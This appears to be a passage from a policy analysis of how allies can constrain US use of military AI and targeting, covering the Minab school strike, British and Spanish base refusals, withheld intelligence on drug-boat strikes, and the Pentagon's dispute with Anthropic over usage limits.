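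A test with few participants can expose a serious problem. If 12 of 20 officers approve a false target, the display or the training is bad, and no more data is needed to show it. A good result is much less informative. If all 20 officers reject the false target, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures among 20 people. To lower that upper limit to 1%, about 300 officers would all have to reject the target. Asking each officer to judge several targets would produce more data, but one person's answers tend to be similar, and people get tired.

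Testers can also track where officers look or ask how tired they feel. Eye tracking might show that an officer never looked at the playground next to a target, but it can't show what an officer who did look concluded from it. Computer models of officers would be a cheaper way to run thousands of cases, but Helmer and colleagues don't think validated models are possible yet.

They recommend that militaries repeat the tests when the place or manner of use changes, in the war zone if necessary. Sharing the results could build confidence between partners, though Manoj Harjani, a speaker at the session, warned that governments may judge a testing standard by who wrote it. The results can also help an enemy, since a tank crew could exploit the knowledge that tyres confuse the software.

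### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Satellite images show a fence separating it from the base by 2016 and, later, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

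The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. A preliminary American military inquiry concluded that it did, according to New York Times reporting published in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the same, and that the American commander told Congress the attack "correlated" with a US strike. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

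Those officials largely agree that the data was out of date. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, prepared the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as a military target. An official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as much as seven years earlier, but the people who prepared targets apparently never learned of this. The Pentagon's no-strike list might have protected the building, but a former official in the office that was updating the list said colleagues knew it was out of date. The updating stopped when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff.

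Human review also failed, though accounts of how it failed rest on fewer sources. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence to approve strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets.

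Accounts conflict about AI's role. The military certainly used AI in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports decisions, helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. It is much less clear what Maven did with this building. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon that question in March, according to the Air Force Times.

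In the same month, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought analysts had listed the base, a fixed target, well before the war, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

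Later articles, however, cite reports that AI played a part. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) refers to reporting that an algorithm identified the target and human reviewers missed the error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) mentions media reports that blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Old data and AI could both have contributed. Analysts may have created the false entry years ago, and software may then have moved it up a list faster than anybody checked it. For now, AI's part in this strike is an allegation, and the role of the old data is much better documented.

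An ally would have learned nothing useful about Minab from a signed approval. If the reports are right, commanders approved the strike without understanding that the building was a school. They may also have had little time. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. But many people work on targets at once, and analysts should have been able to check a fixed target long before the war. Albergotti adds that reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last day or two.

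International law also requires more than a signature. The United Nations mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the outdated intelligence. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the lawyer Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

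A partner officer who examined 60 of the 1,000 targets would have had only a 6% chance of picking the school. But commanders reportedly dismissed warnings about other targets too, so the officer could have noticed the pattern without examining the school. A count of dismissed warnings might also have revealed it. The count would have been better evidence about human control than any test of Maven's accuracy, and a partner could have supplied it without naming any targets.

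An ally would have struggled to get that count. According to Cohen, Central Command allowed only a few officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews, and it restricted basic planning details that the American armed services normally share with one another. By July, senators had spent months asking for the investigation's findings without receiving them. A foreign government that only hosts aircraft can't expect to see more than Congress does, unless it has made access a condition beforehand.

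An ally that buys targeting software has a better opportunity to ask for safeguards. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent such harm and so don't get them. A buyer could require the software to show the age of every image and record each dismissed warning. Both features would help the buyer's own officers even if no inspector read the records.

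### Whether allies need proof

Allies have often relied on each other's judgement without proof of this kind, as they did at Kunduz and Hawija. Such trust can fail even inside one government. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the building. The building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the strike killed three people.

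Reputation can still keep a partner fairly honest if the relationship is valuable enough. Suppose that secretly dropping a constraint saves a military 10 units, as in the earlier example, and that it would lose future help worth 100 units if exposed. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. So allies who expect to cooperate for decades don't need to inspect every attack. Occasional checks may be enough if they really would withdraw their help after catching a partner cheating.

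It isn't clear that military alliances would reward constraints on AI weapons. On 22 September 2026, five days after the United Nations mission published its findings on Minab, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers worry about depending more on an ally they don't trust, and about a "kill switch", presumably an American ability to disable systems that Britain relies on. Britain went ahead despite these worries, perhaps because it had received private assurances, or because it values American technology so much that Minab made little difference.

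Reputation also depends on what becomes public. Civilian deaths usually become public, at least in part, and journalists had reported the outdated data within two weeks of the strike on the school. Events in the operations room are much easier to hide. Nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't published an account of who checked the target or what Maven contributed. Allies can therefore judge a partner by the number of civilians it kills, which the American officers in Lushenko's experiment cared about most. This gives the partner a reason to avoid disasters, but the partner could stop reviewing targets properly and keep its good reputation until a disaster happened.

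## Intelligence and bases refused in 2025 and 2026

Some allies withheld help from the United States without waiting for proof about individual attacks. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, Britain, Canada, Colombia and the Netherlands reportedly limited the intelligence they shared, and Britain and Spain refused the use of bases. These decisions show how much the United States needed its partners' help and whether it changed its conduct to get it. They are much weaker evidence of whether partners withhold help from AI systems they distrust, because most of these governments objected to the use of force on legal grounds, and none cited an AI system as its reason.

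### Intelligence on suspected drug boats

In September 2025, the US military began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs through the Caribbean, and it later attacked boats in the Pacific too. Until then, the Coast Guard had stopped such boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs. Britain controls several Caribbean territories and keeps intelligence assets there, and for years it had helped the Americans find the boats. It typically sent the information to a task force in Florida where partner countries have representatives.

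*UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, CNN, November 2025) reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence with the United States more than a month earlier. According to unnamed sources, British officials believed the American strikes on boats were illegal and didn't want Britain to be complicit in them. The strikes had killed 76 people by the time of the report. The British embassy in Washington did not respond to CNN. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the report "false", but Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* notes that he didn't explain why.

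Canada took a narrower step. Its forces kept helping the Coast Guard intercept suspected traffickers, as they had for nearly two decades, but Bertrand's sources said Canada had told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes. In public, a Canadian defence spokesperson said only that the country's activities were "separate and distinct" from the strikes.

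Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, went further than either. In a post on X, he ordered all levels of law enforcement intelligence to suspend communications with US security agencies as long as the missile attacks on boats continued. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) quoted the order in a letter to Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence. It isn't clear how fully the Colombian agencies obeyed the order.

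The Dutch decision concerned more than boats. In October 2025, the heads of the civilian and military intelligence services said publicly that they had become more selective about what they shared with the Americans, including intelligence on Russia. The military chief said that "sometimes we don't share things anymore". The civilian chief spoke of being alert to the politicisation of Dutch intelligence and to human rights violations. These concerns are about the government receiving the intelligence, so a better targeting system would not address them.

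European allies had withheld intelligence from the United States long before it had much military AI. According to Just Security, Germany and others froze some intelligence sharing after learning of American torture and secret transfers of prisoners following the 11 September 2001 attacks. France reduced its cooperation because it considered the 2003 invasion of Iraq unlawful.

### Stopping the information or limiting its use

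Suppose a British radar operator sees a speedboat heading north from Venezuela. Before September 2025, the operator's report would have gone to Florida, and a Coast Guard ship might have stopped the boat. If Britain now withholds the report, nobody can use it to bomb the crew, but the Coast Guard can't use it to arrest them either. Canada's condition still allows the arrests, so the United States loses less and there is less damage to a policy Canada supports.

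Canada's condition is harder to enforce, however. An American analyst who has read a boat's noon position in a Canadian report can't forget it when a colleague asks where to send a drone. To check compliance, Canada would need to know which reports contributed to each strike. Images that an ally lent for training targeting software would raise the same problem. Once the software has learned from them, the ally can't easily ensure that what it learned is used only for arrests.

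Just Security argues that even diplomatic assurances would probably not reduce a partner's legal risk enough. The United States had by then carried out about 20 strikes and openly said it would carry out more, so a state that supplied a boat's location couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. Human rights law might also hold an assisting state responsible for knowingly taking a risk, a lower standard than the knowledge required by Article 16 on state responsibility. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't tell whether these governments stopped on legal advice or because they thought it prudent.

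If assurances aren't enough, a partner has less to gain from a recorded or coded constraint on how the Americans use its data. The legal problem with the Caribbean strikes was that they killed people the Coast Guard could have arrested, and having an officer carefully approve each strike would not have solved it.

### The strikes continued

Just Security counted about 20 strikes in November 2025, which had killed 83 people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counted 73 disclosed strikes by 30 November 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reported another on 5 December, which brought the death toll to at least 248. About two thirds of the deaths came after the refusals had become public.

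The pace of strikes did slow, from about eight a month (20 in roughly two and a half months) to about four a month (the next 53 in just over a year). Losing British and Colombian information could have contributed, but traffickers may also have changed their routes or sent fewer boats, and from February the American military was also fighting Iran. The Americans evidently still had enough information to find boats. Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the campaign, attributed the strike of 30 November to "confirmed intelligence" without saying where it came from.

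Objections from inside the US military didn't stop the campaign either. Bertrand reports that Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, questioned the legality of the strikes and offered to resign in a tense meeting with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Government lawyers had raised similar concerns. More than a year later, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) still reported doubts about whether the strikes were legal.

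Mexico may have achieved more by offering help. It opposed the strikes and then announced an arrangement with the United States under which the Mexican navy would intercept boats near Mexico's coasts, to prevent further lethal attacks there. If the arrangement worked, the Americans had less reason to bomb a boat that a Mexican crew could board. A partner that withholds information leaves the United States with the same problem and fewer ways to solve it, whereas Mexico offered to solve it by other means. The argument that alliances reward constraint is mostly about what partners can withhold, and offers like Mexico's probably deserve more weight in it.

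Britain's own refusal was also less complete than it sounds. *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, cites defence ministry records showing that British personnel served on US Navy ships in the Caribbean during the period of the strikes. Serving on a ship doesn't necessarily mean taking part in a strike, but a government worried about complicity would presumably want to know what those ships were doing. The two militaries are so closely integrated that Britain can't withdraw from an American campaign just by stopping one flow of data.

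The House Democrats feared a more general loss, calling alliances a "force multiplier" that neither China nor Russia can match. They asked Gabbard how the reported limits would harm American security. That harm might take years to appear. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend among allies towards greater autonomy in intelligence. An ally with its own satellites would be freer to refuse American requests, because it would lose less if the Americans stopped sharing intelligence in response.

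### Fairford and Diego Garcia before the war

American bombers often use two British bases, RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Long-standing agreements allow the United States to use them only for military operations that the British government has agreed to in advance. In February 2026, as President Trump considered attacking Iran, The Times reported that Britain had not agreed to their use in an attack. The reported reason was again the risk of complicity under international law.

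TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* explains what the United States stood to lose. Diego Garcia is about 2,300 miles from Iran's eastern border and Fairford is about 2,500 miles from its western one. Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, the home of the B-2 stealth bomber, is about 6,500 miles away. A rough calculation shows how much the distance matters, if a bomber flies at 500 miles an hour and spends 24 hours on the ground between missions:

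| Base | Round trip to the border | Missions per bomber in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Whiteman | 26 hours | 3.4 |
| Fairford | 10 hours | 4.9 |
| Diego Garcia | 9 hours | 5.1 |

Without the British bases, each bomber flies about a third fewer missions. If mechanics could prepare each bomber in 12 hours, it would fly 4.4 missions from Whiteman or 7.6 from Fairford, so the refusal would cut missions by an even larger share. The longer flights also tire the crews and wear out the aircraft.

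Losing access to a base matters more in a longer campaign. In June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in a single night with B-2s that flew from Missouri and back. Britain had said beforehand that it would have to approve any use of Diego Garcia for such a raid, and the United States did not ask. A closer base lets bombers fly again sooner, which hardly matters when each flies only once but matters a great deal in a campaign lasting weeks.

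TWZ found signs that the refusal was already affecting American plans. In spring 2025, six B-2s moved to Diego Garcia in a show of force aimed mainly at Iran. In February 2026, no bombers had arrived there, although the rest of the build-up continued and scores of fighters, tankers and radar planes were passing through two other British bases, Mildenhall and Lakenheath. Britain was apparently refusing to let the United States launch attacks from its bases, while still letting aircraft stop there on their way to join an attack.

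The United States had other airfields to consider, since its bombers have trained in the Azores, in Iceland and on Wake Island. But Fairford and Diego Garcia already have the equipment to keep bombers flying day after day. Portugal and Iceland would also have had to approve attacks from their soil, so moving the bombers might only have led to the same dispute with another government.

### The permission of 1 March

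The war began on 28 February without the British bases. On 1 March, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the United States could use them for limited defensive strikes. The defence secretary, Healey, told Parliament in *Middle East Update Oral Statement* that the first American bomber landed at Fairford on 6 March. Scanlon (2026) describes the arrival of more in *US B-1B Lancers arrive at RAF Fairford as strikes on Iran intensify*. The Americans therefore fought for about six days without bombers at Fairford. TWZ had forecast that a lasting refusal would reduce the bombers' role in the war, but the refusal ended too soon to show by how much.

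Britain changed its position because of Iran's attacks more than because of any American safeguard. Healey told Parliament that Iran had attacked ten countries in the first day of its retaliation, hitting Kuwait's national airport and hotels in Dubai and Bahrain. Britain had friends to defend and its own troops in the region, some of them within a few hundred yards of an Iranian strike. He said the government had adapted to changing circumstances and agreed to "a new US request". The threat had made Britain less selective as a host, as in the earlier model.

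Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) sets out the limits Britain placed on American operations from its bases. The Americans could attack missile facilities in Iran that had been involved in strikes on Britain's regional allies, which the attorney general's summary described as countries "not previously involved in the conflict". Chatham House takes this to mean that bombers from Fairford could not carry out strikes to protect Israel or the American forces in the region.

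This was a real constraint on the use of British bases, and the United States reportedly negotiated it with Britain. It limited the type of target and the purpose of the attack, much as an ally might one day limit an autonomous drone to missile launchers. It applied only to missions from British bases, so American aircraft could still attack any other target from elsewhere. The two countries had settled on separate national rules, and the stricter rules covered two runways.

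Chatham House doubts that anyone could apply the limit in practice. Suppose one launcher fires at Kuwait on Monday and at Israel on Tuesday. A bomber from Fairford would be allowed to attack it on Wednesday because it had fired at Kuwait. The bomber would not be allowed to attack another launcher a few miles away that had fired only at Israel, even though that launcher may well fire at Kuwait the next day. American pilots might also find it hard to accept that they can't attack a missile that threatens their own colleagues.

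Software wouldn't make this easier. An image-recognition program can find both launchers, but they look the same, and only a record of past launches distinguishes them. Somebody would have to trace each missile back to its launcher and follow the launcher whenever it moved. Programmers can write a limit like "launchers only" into a drone's code quite directly, but "launchers that have attacked our friends" depends on intelligence the drone doesn't have.

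The limit also offered Britain little protection from Iran. Chatham House points out that the Iranians couldn't tell which strikes from British bases were meant to defend Kuwait and which belonged to the wider war. A constraint that only allies can see gives the enemy no reason to spare the host, though it may satisfy the host's lawyers. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that any base used to launch attacks on Iranian territory was a legitimate target.

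### Whether Britain checked

On 2 March, members of Parliament began asking how the government would make sure the Americans respected the limit. Langford, writing in the UK Defence Journal, reports further answers from the defence minister Al Carns. Carns answered another question in April, and the Ministry of Defence was still answering similar questions in June.

| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
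| 2 March | Will Britain approve targets, monitor each strike, and suspend access if a strike hits something else? | "Longstanding operational arrangements for partners and allies" will apply |
| After the 1 March announcement | Can Britain refuse individual targets, and will it publish a list of strikes? | No comment on foreign nations' military operations |
| 13 April | Does the ministry monitor the outcomes of strikes, including civilian casualties? | A restatement of the permitted targets, then no comment |
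| 3 June | What safeguards ensure that the strikes comply with humanitarian law? | Ministers consider permissions case by case, including the legal and policy frameworks |

These answers don't show whether Britain checked anything. Britain could have given them whether it reviewed every target in private or none at all. A government that did review targets would have good reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could reveal American plans and make Britain look more like a participant in the war.

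Human Rights Watch put eleven questions to the attorney general, including whether Britain took part in selecting or verifying targets, whether it monitored the results, and what American conduct would cause it to withdraw access to its bases. It argued that Britain had proved, by limiting the Americans' targets, that it could influence them, and so had a stronger duty to make sure they respected the law. The British government, however, maintains that Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions doesn't oblige a state to ensure that other states respect the conventions, a position it had restated in a recent court case. This position gives its lawyers one less reason to demand information about each strike.

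Human Rights Watch also gave reasons to distrust American safeguards in particular. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Hegseth had also complained of "stupid rules of engagement". If partners withheld bases from militaries whose targeting they distrusted, this record should have made Britain less willing to open its bases. But Britain opened them the day after the strike on the school in Minab, although American responsibility for the strike was not yet public.

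Britain could have checked quite a lot about American compliance with the limit after the strikes. Its staff at Fairford could count departures, but they could not tell from a takeoff what a bomber would attack. To judge compliance, they would need the coordinates of each target and a record of what that site had fired at. Britain had some of this information because its jets were shooting down Iranian drones over the region and its officers worked in the region's defence coordination centres. Checking even a sample of targets, chosen by British officers, would have shown whether the Americans were taking the limit seriously.

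### How the permission grew

The permitted targets expanded within weeks. Langford reports answers that covered missile facilities involved in strikes on regional allies. By 13 April, the list also included facilities involved in strikes on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers use to carry oil out of the Gulf. Protecting merchant ships is easy to defend, but the change shows that a host can loosen its constraint during a war without its guest offering anything visible in return.

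The permission remained in place after Britain changed prime ministers. In July, as the United States prepared to widen its campaign, Trump threatened to attack Iran's civilian infrastructure. South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, who was about to take office, planned to be "upfront" with Trump. Days later, i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026) reported that Burnham had kept Starmer's policy, which let the United States continue using Diego Garcia and Fairford for operations that Britain described as defensive.

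*UK 'ready to defend itself' after Iran criticises US using British bases* (Thompson, 2026) reports that by 24 July the United States had attacked Iran on 13 consecutive nights. It isn't publicly known how many of those attacks began at a British base, or how many bombers the limit stopped from flying. The word "defensive" let Burnham support an ally without endorsing its threats against power stations or bridges, though a critic could say it also let him support an expanding war while claiming to stay out of it.

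The US bombers eventually left Fairford because of the threat of an attack. ABC News' *US Air Force removes all bombers from British air base* (2026) reported on 4 October that they had gone home after an investigation into a planned attack on the base. Turse (2026) writes in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* that there were 12 bombers, and quotes an American official who described a plot to use multiple drones. Police had arrested six people over an earlier suspected attack on Fairford and later released them on bail. Burnham said there were "strong indications" of an Iranian role in that suspected attack.

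Iran, or people acting for it, may have denied the United States the use of a base that British lawyers had decided it could use. A promise to respect a host's limits is less useful if the host can't protect the base, because a military that follows every condition can still lose access. That risk gives its planners a reason to prepare to fight without the base, which would also reduce the harm from any later refusal.

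### Spain's refusal

Spain allowed no such exception. From the start of the war, it refused the use of Rota and Morón, two southern bases it operates jointly with the United States. At the end of March, it said its airspace was closed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Spain says its airspace is off-limits to U.S. planes* quotes the defence minister, Margarita Robles, who called the war "profoundly illegal and profoundly unjust". She said her government had made this clear to the American military from the beginning.

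The airspace decision was unusual even among allies that oppose an American war. In 2003, France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq but let American and British jets cross their territory, and Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, defended this as a practice that allies must respect. Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its soil but also allowed overflights. The closest precedent was in 1986, when France and Italy closed their airspace to an American operation against Libya. Bombers based in England had to fly around the continent and in through the Strait of Gibraltar, but the raid went ahead.

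It isn't clear how many American flights had to take another route in 2026. A tanker that can't use Morón can work from a base in another country, and an aircraft crossing the Atlantic can avoid Spain, but both may use more fuel or need more refuelling. These changes would probably mostly affect support aircraft, which carry the fuel and supplies for a long air campaign. None of this appears to have changed which Iranian targets the Americans attacked or how they chose them.

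Spain was also less able than Britain to attach a useful condition. Britain accepted that strikes protecting the Gulf states were lawful, so it could permit those and exclude the rest. The Spanish government rejected the whole war. An offer from Washington to have a person approve every target, or to send no autonomous weapons through Rota, would have met none of Robles's objections.

### Threats and their effect

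The United States responded to the refusals with threats. The Times claimed that Trump withdrew his support for Britain's planned deal over Diego Garcia after Britain refused the use of its bases. Under the deal, Britain would transfer the surrounding islands to Mauritius and lease the base back for 99 years. Trump spoke to Starmer on a Tuesday evening in February, and the next day he criticized the lease online and said an attack on Iran might require both bases. TWZ lists the Diego Garcia dispute among the reported causes of the refusal, so it is unclear whether the dispute or the refusal came first.

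Chatham House presumes that Britain granted permission on 1 March partly to ease Trump's fury. If so, American anger helped to reopen the bases, though the Iranian attacks that weekend gave Starmer a better public reason. The two pressures came so close together that nobody outside the government can tell how much each one mattered.

Trump threatened to cut trade with Spain after it refused the use of its bases at Rota and Morón. When Spain closed its airspace, Rubio complained about the whole alliance. He said one of NATO's benefits to the United States was the right to station forces where it would not normally have bases. He said the arrangement would have to be "reexamined" if allies expected American protection but denied the United States those bases when it needed them.

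That is a plain admission that the United States needs what its partners have. It also shows how need can lead to threats instead of concessions. A government that depends on a runway might accept the owner's conditions, but one much stronger than the owner may think it easier to punish a refusal.

Spain did not change its position after the threats. On 18 June, Robles told the Americans that Spain would never support military action without the backing of international law, according to ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026). Two weeks later, Libertad Digital's *EEUU sigue "decepcionado" con España por el gasto en Defensa* (2026) reported that Washington was still disappointed about the bases and Spanish defence spending. It also reported that Washington was considering giving priority in military contracts and political access to the allies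 that raised their spending most. Trump had already threatened Spanish trade over defence spending in 2025, so any penalty might have followed even without the dispute over Iran.

American forces stayed in Spain after the quarrel. In late July, Moreno Mena (2026) reported in *Estados Unidos lanza la “revisión” de su despliegue militar en Europa*, the United States began reviewing its forces in Europe while thousands of its troops remained at Rota and Morón. A month later, Zapico (2026), in *Estados Unidos amplía funciones en la base de Morón*, described the Americans expanding their activities at Morón despite the friction, and thought them indifferent to limits set by others. In October, according to the Ministerio de Defensa's *La ministra de Defensa asiste en Rota a la bienvenida del buque* (2026), Robles welcomed another American destroyer to Rota, whose arrival completed an expansion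 of NATO's missile shield.

Spain had kept its bases out of the war with Iran, and by the autumn the Americans had not left them. Washington uses Rota for purposes that have little to do with Iran, so leaving would have hurt both countries. This mutual dependence makes a refusal safer for the host than the threats suggest. It also limits what a refusal can achieve, because the Americans kept their other uses of Rota and could fight Iran without it.

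### No refusal over AI

None of these refusals was about an AI system. Britain, Canada and Colombia objected to killing suspected traffickers at sea, and the Dutch services worried about human rights and the political use of their intelligence. Britain and Spain objected to the Iran war on legal grounds. In its letter, Human Rights Watch said that the school strike raised questions about the role of AI or automated systems in choosing targets. But it didn't ask Britain to close its bases to such systems, and the ministers didn't mention them in their answers.

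In the model of bases and intelligence, constraining an AI system is rewarded only if a partner is more likely to help a constrained system than an unconstrained one. Spain would have refused to help either kind for this war. Britain refused to help either kind before 1 March, and after that date it would apparently have helped either, as long as the target was on its list. Constraining a system therefore made almost no difference to the probability of getting help, so the reward for doing so was close to zero.

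Testing the argument would require a case in which a host country treats two systems differently within the same operation. For example, Britain might allow crewed bombers to attack launchers from Fairford but refuse drones that choose their own targets, or allow the drones only if a person had to approve each attack. The United States used AI to help select targets in Iran, so Britain had an opportunity to ask about it and may have done so privately.

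The disputes still offer some evidence that allies could impose such a condition. They show that close allies are willing to refuse American requests during a war, and that Washington will negotiate over the use of a base it wants. A rule requiring human approval might be easier to check than the British limit, because inspectors could look at a drone's settings before take-off, whereas checking the purpose of a strike requires intelligence about the target.

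But the Americans were already willing to comply with the British limit. They wanted to destroy Iranian missile launchers, and they could attack everything else from other places. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would apply to every mission from the base, including the ones both governments wanted. If the Americans found that too slow, they could fly the bombers from Missouri instead, but on the rough figures above, they would fly about a third fewer missions.

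## How alliances can loosen constraints

Britain could limit American missions from Fairford because it controlled the runway. With military AI, the United States more often controls what its allies need. An American company built the software that NATO's headquarters use to combine intelligence, and the Pentagon is pressing American AI companies to drop their own limits on military use. Allies that can't work without American software may end up following American rules.

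An alliance could loosen a member's constraints without threatening it. Suppose an American program ranks targets and lets an officer approve 20 with one click, while Denmark requires its officers to study each target separately. The Danish officers would finish last in every joint exercise, and planners would start giving the urgent targets to others. Danish generals who want their country to have influence would then ask for a looser rule. France loosened its limits in Afghanistan for a similar reason. Denmark could keep its rule and accept a smaller part in the operation, but its officers would have to explain that choice after every exercise.

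### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He gave officials 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to all the department's contracts for AI services. He also wanted models free from "usage policy constraints", the limits a company places on how customers use its product.

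The phrase removes limits that go beyond the law, but it doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful. For example, a company might forbid customers to let its model pick drone targets unless a person approves each one. The law of armed conflict doesn't clearly require that approval, so the company would have to drop that condition, though the Pentagon could still require approval through its own orders. According to Defense One's reading of the clause, AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

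Allies also have to ask whose law counts, because the United States accepts some targets that most of its partners consider unlawful.

Hegseth's strategy makes it harder for allies to check American systems, because it treats delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. It says officials should remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

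Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days and the Americans install each one 30 days after its release. Each model is then in service from day 30 to day 90 after release. An ally that finishes its review 45 days after release will have approved the model for three quarters of its time in service. An ally that takes 90 days will approve each model on the day the Americans replace it. The slower ally can speed up its review, use an older model than its partner, or rely on the American tests. Relying on the American tests is easiest, but it leaves the ally with no evidence of its own.

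### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Trump administration accepted the company's usage restrictions at the time. After the January strategy, the Pentagon wanted them removed. Anthropic insisted on keeping the two that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

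The talks failed, and on 27 February Hegseth publicly ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Rosen points out that officials historically used one of the laws involved against suppliers linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei.

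The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it doesn't want a supplier to set limits on lawful operations, and President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

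Hegseth's worry is most serious if a commander discovers a limit only when the model won't perform a task. Officers in Afghanistan had the same complaint about undeclared caveats. A limit written into a contract is less dangerous because planners can assign the forbidden task to another system in advance. But someone still has to interpret the contract, and allied governments have argued for years about what "fully autonomous" means. A commander wouldn't want to settle its meaning with a company's lawyers during an attack.

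The government used two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

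On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

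Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore its limits to American military systems. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under Lin's ruling the Pentagon may still reject Claude because of its restrictions and choose another supplier. The courts are deciding how far the government may punish a company that refuses its terms.

Government policy has meanwhile gone beyond contract language. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, and orders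 an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The United States therefore still accepts limits on military AI, but wants the government alone to set them.

### What the dispute meant for allies

An ally using an American model could previously rely on the company's limits as well as its own. If the company drops its limits to keep the Pentagon as a customer, the ally may lose them too, unless its own contract includes them.

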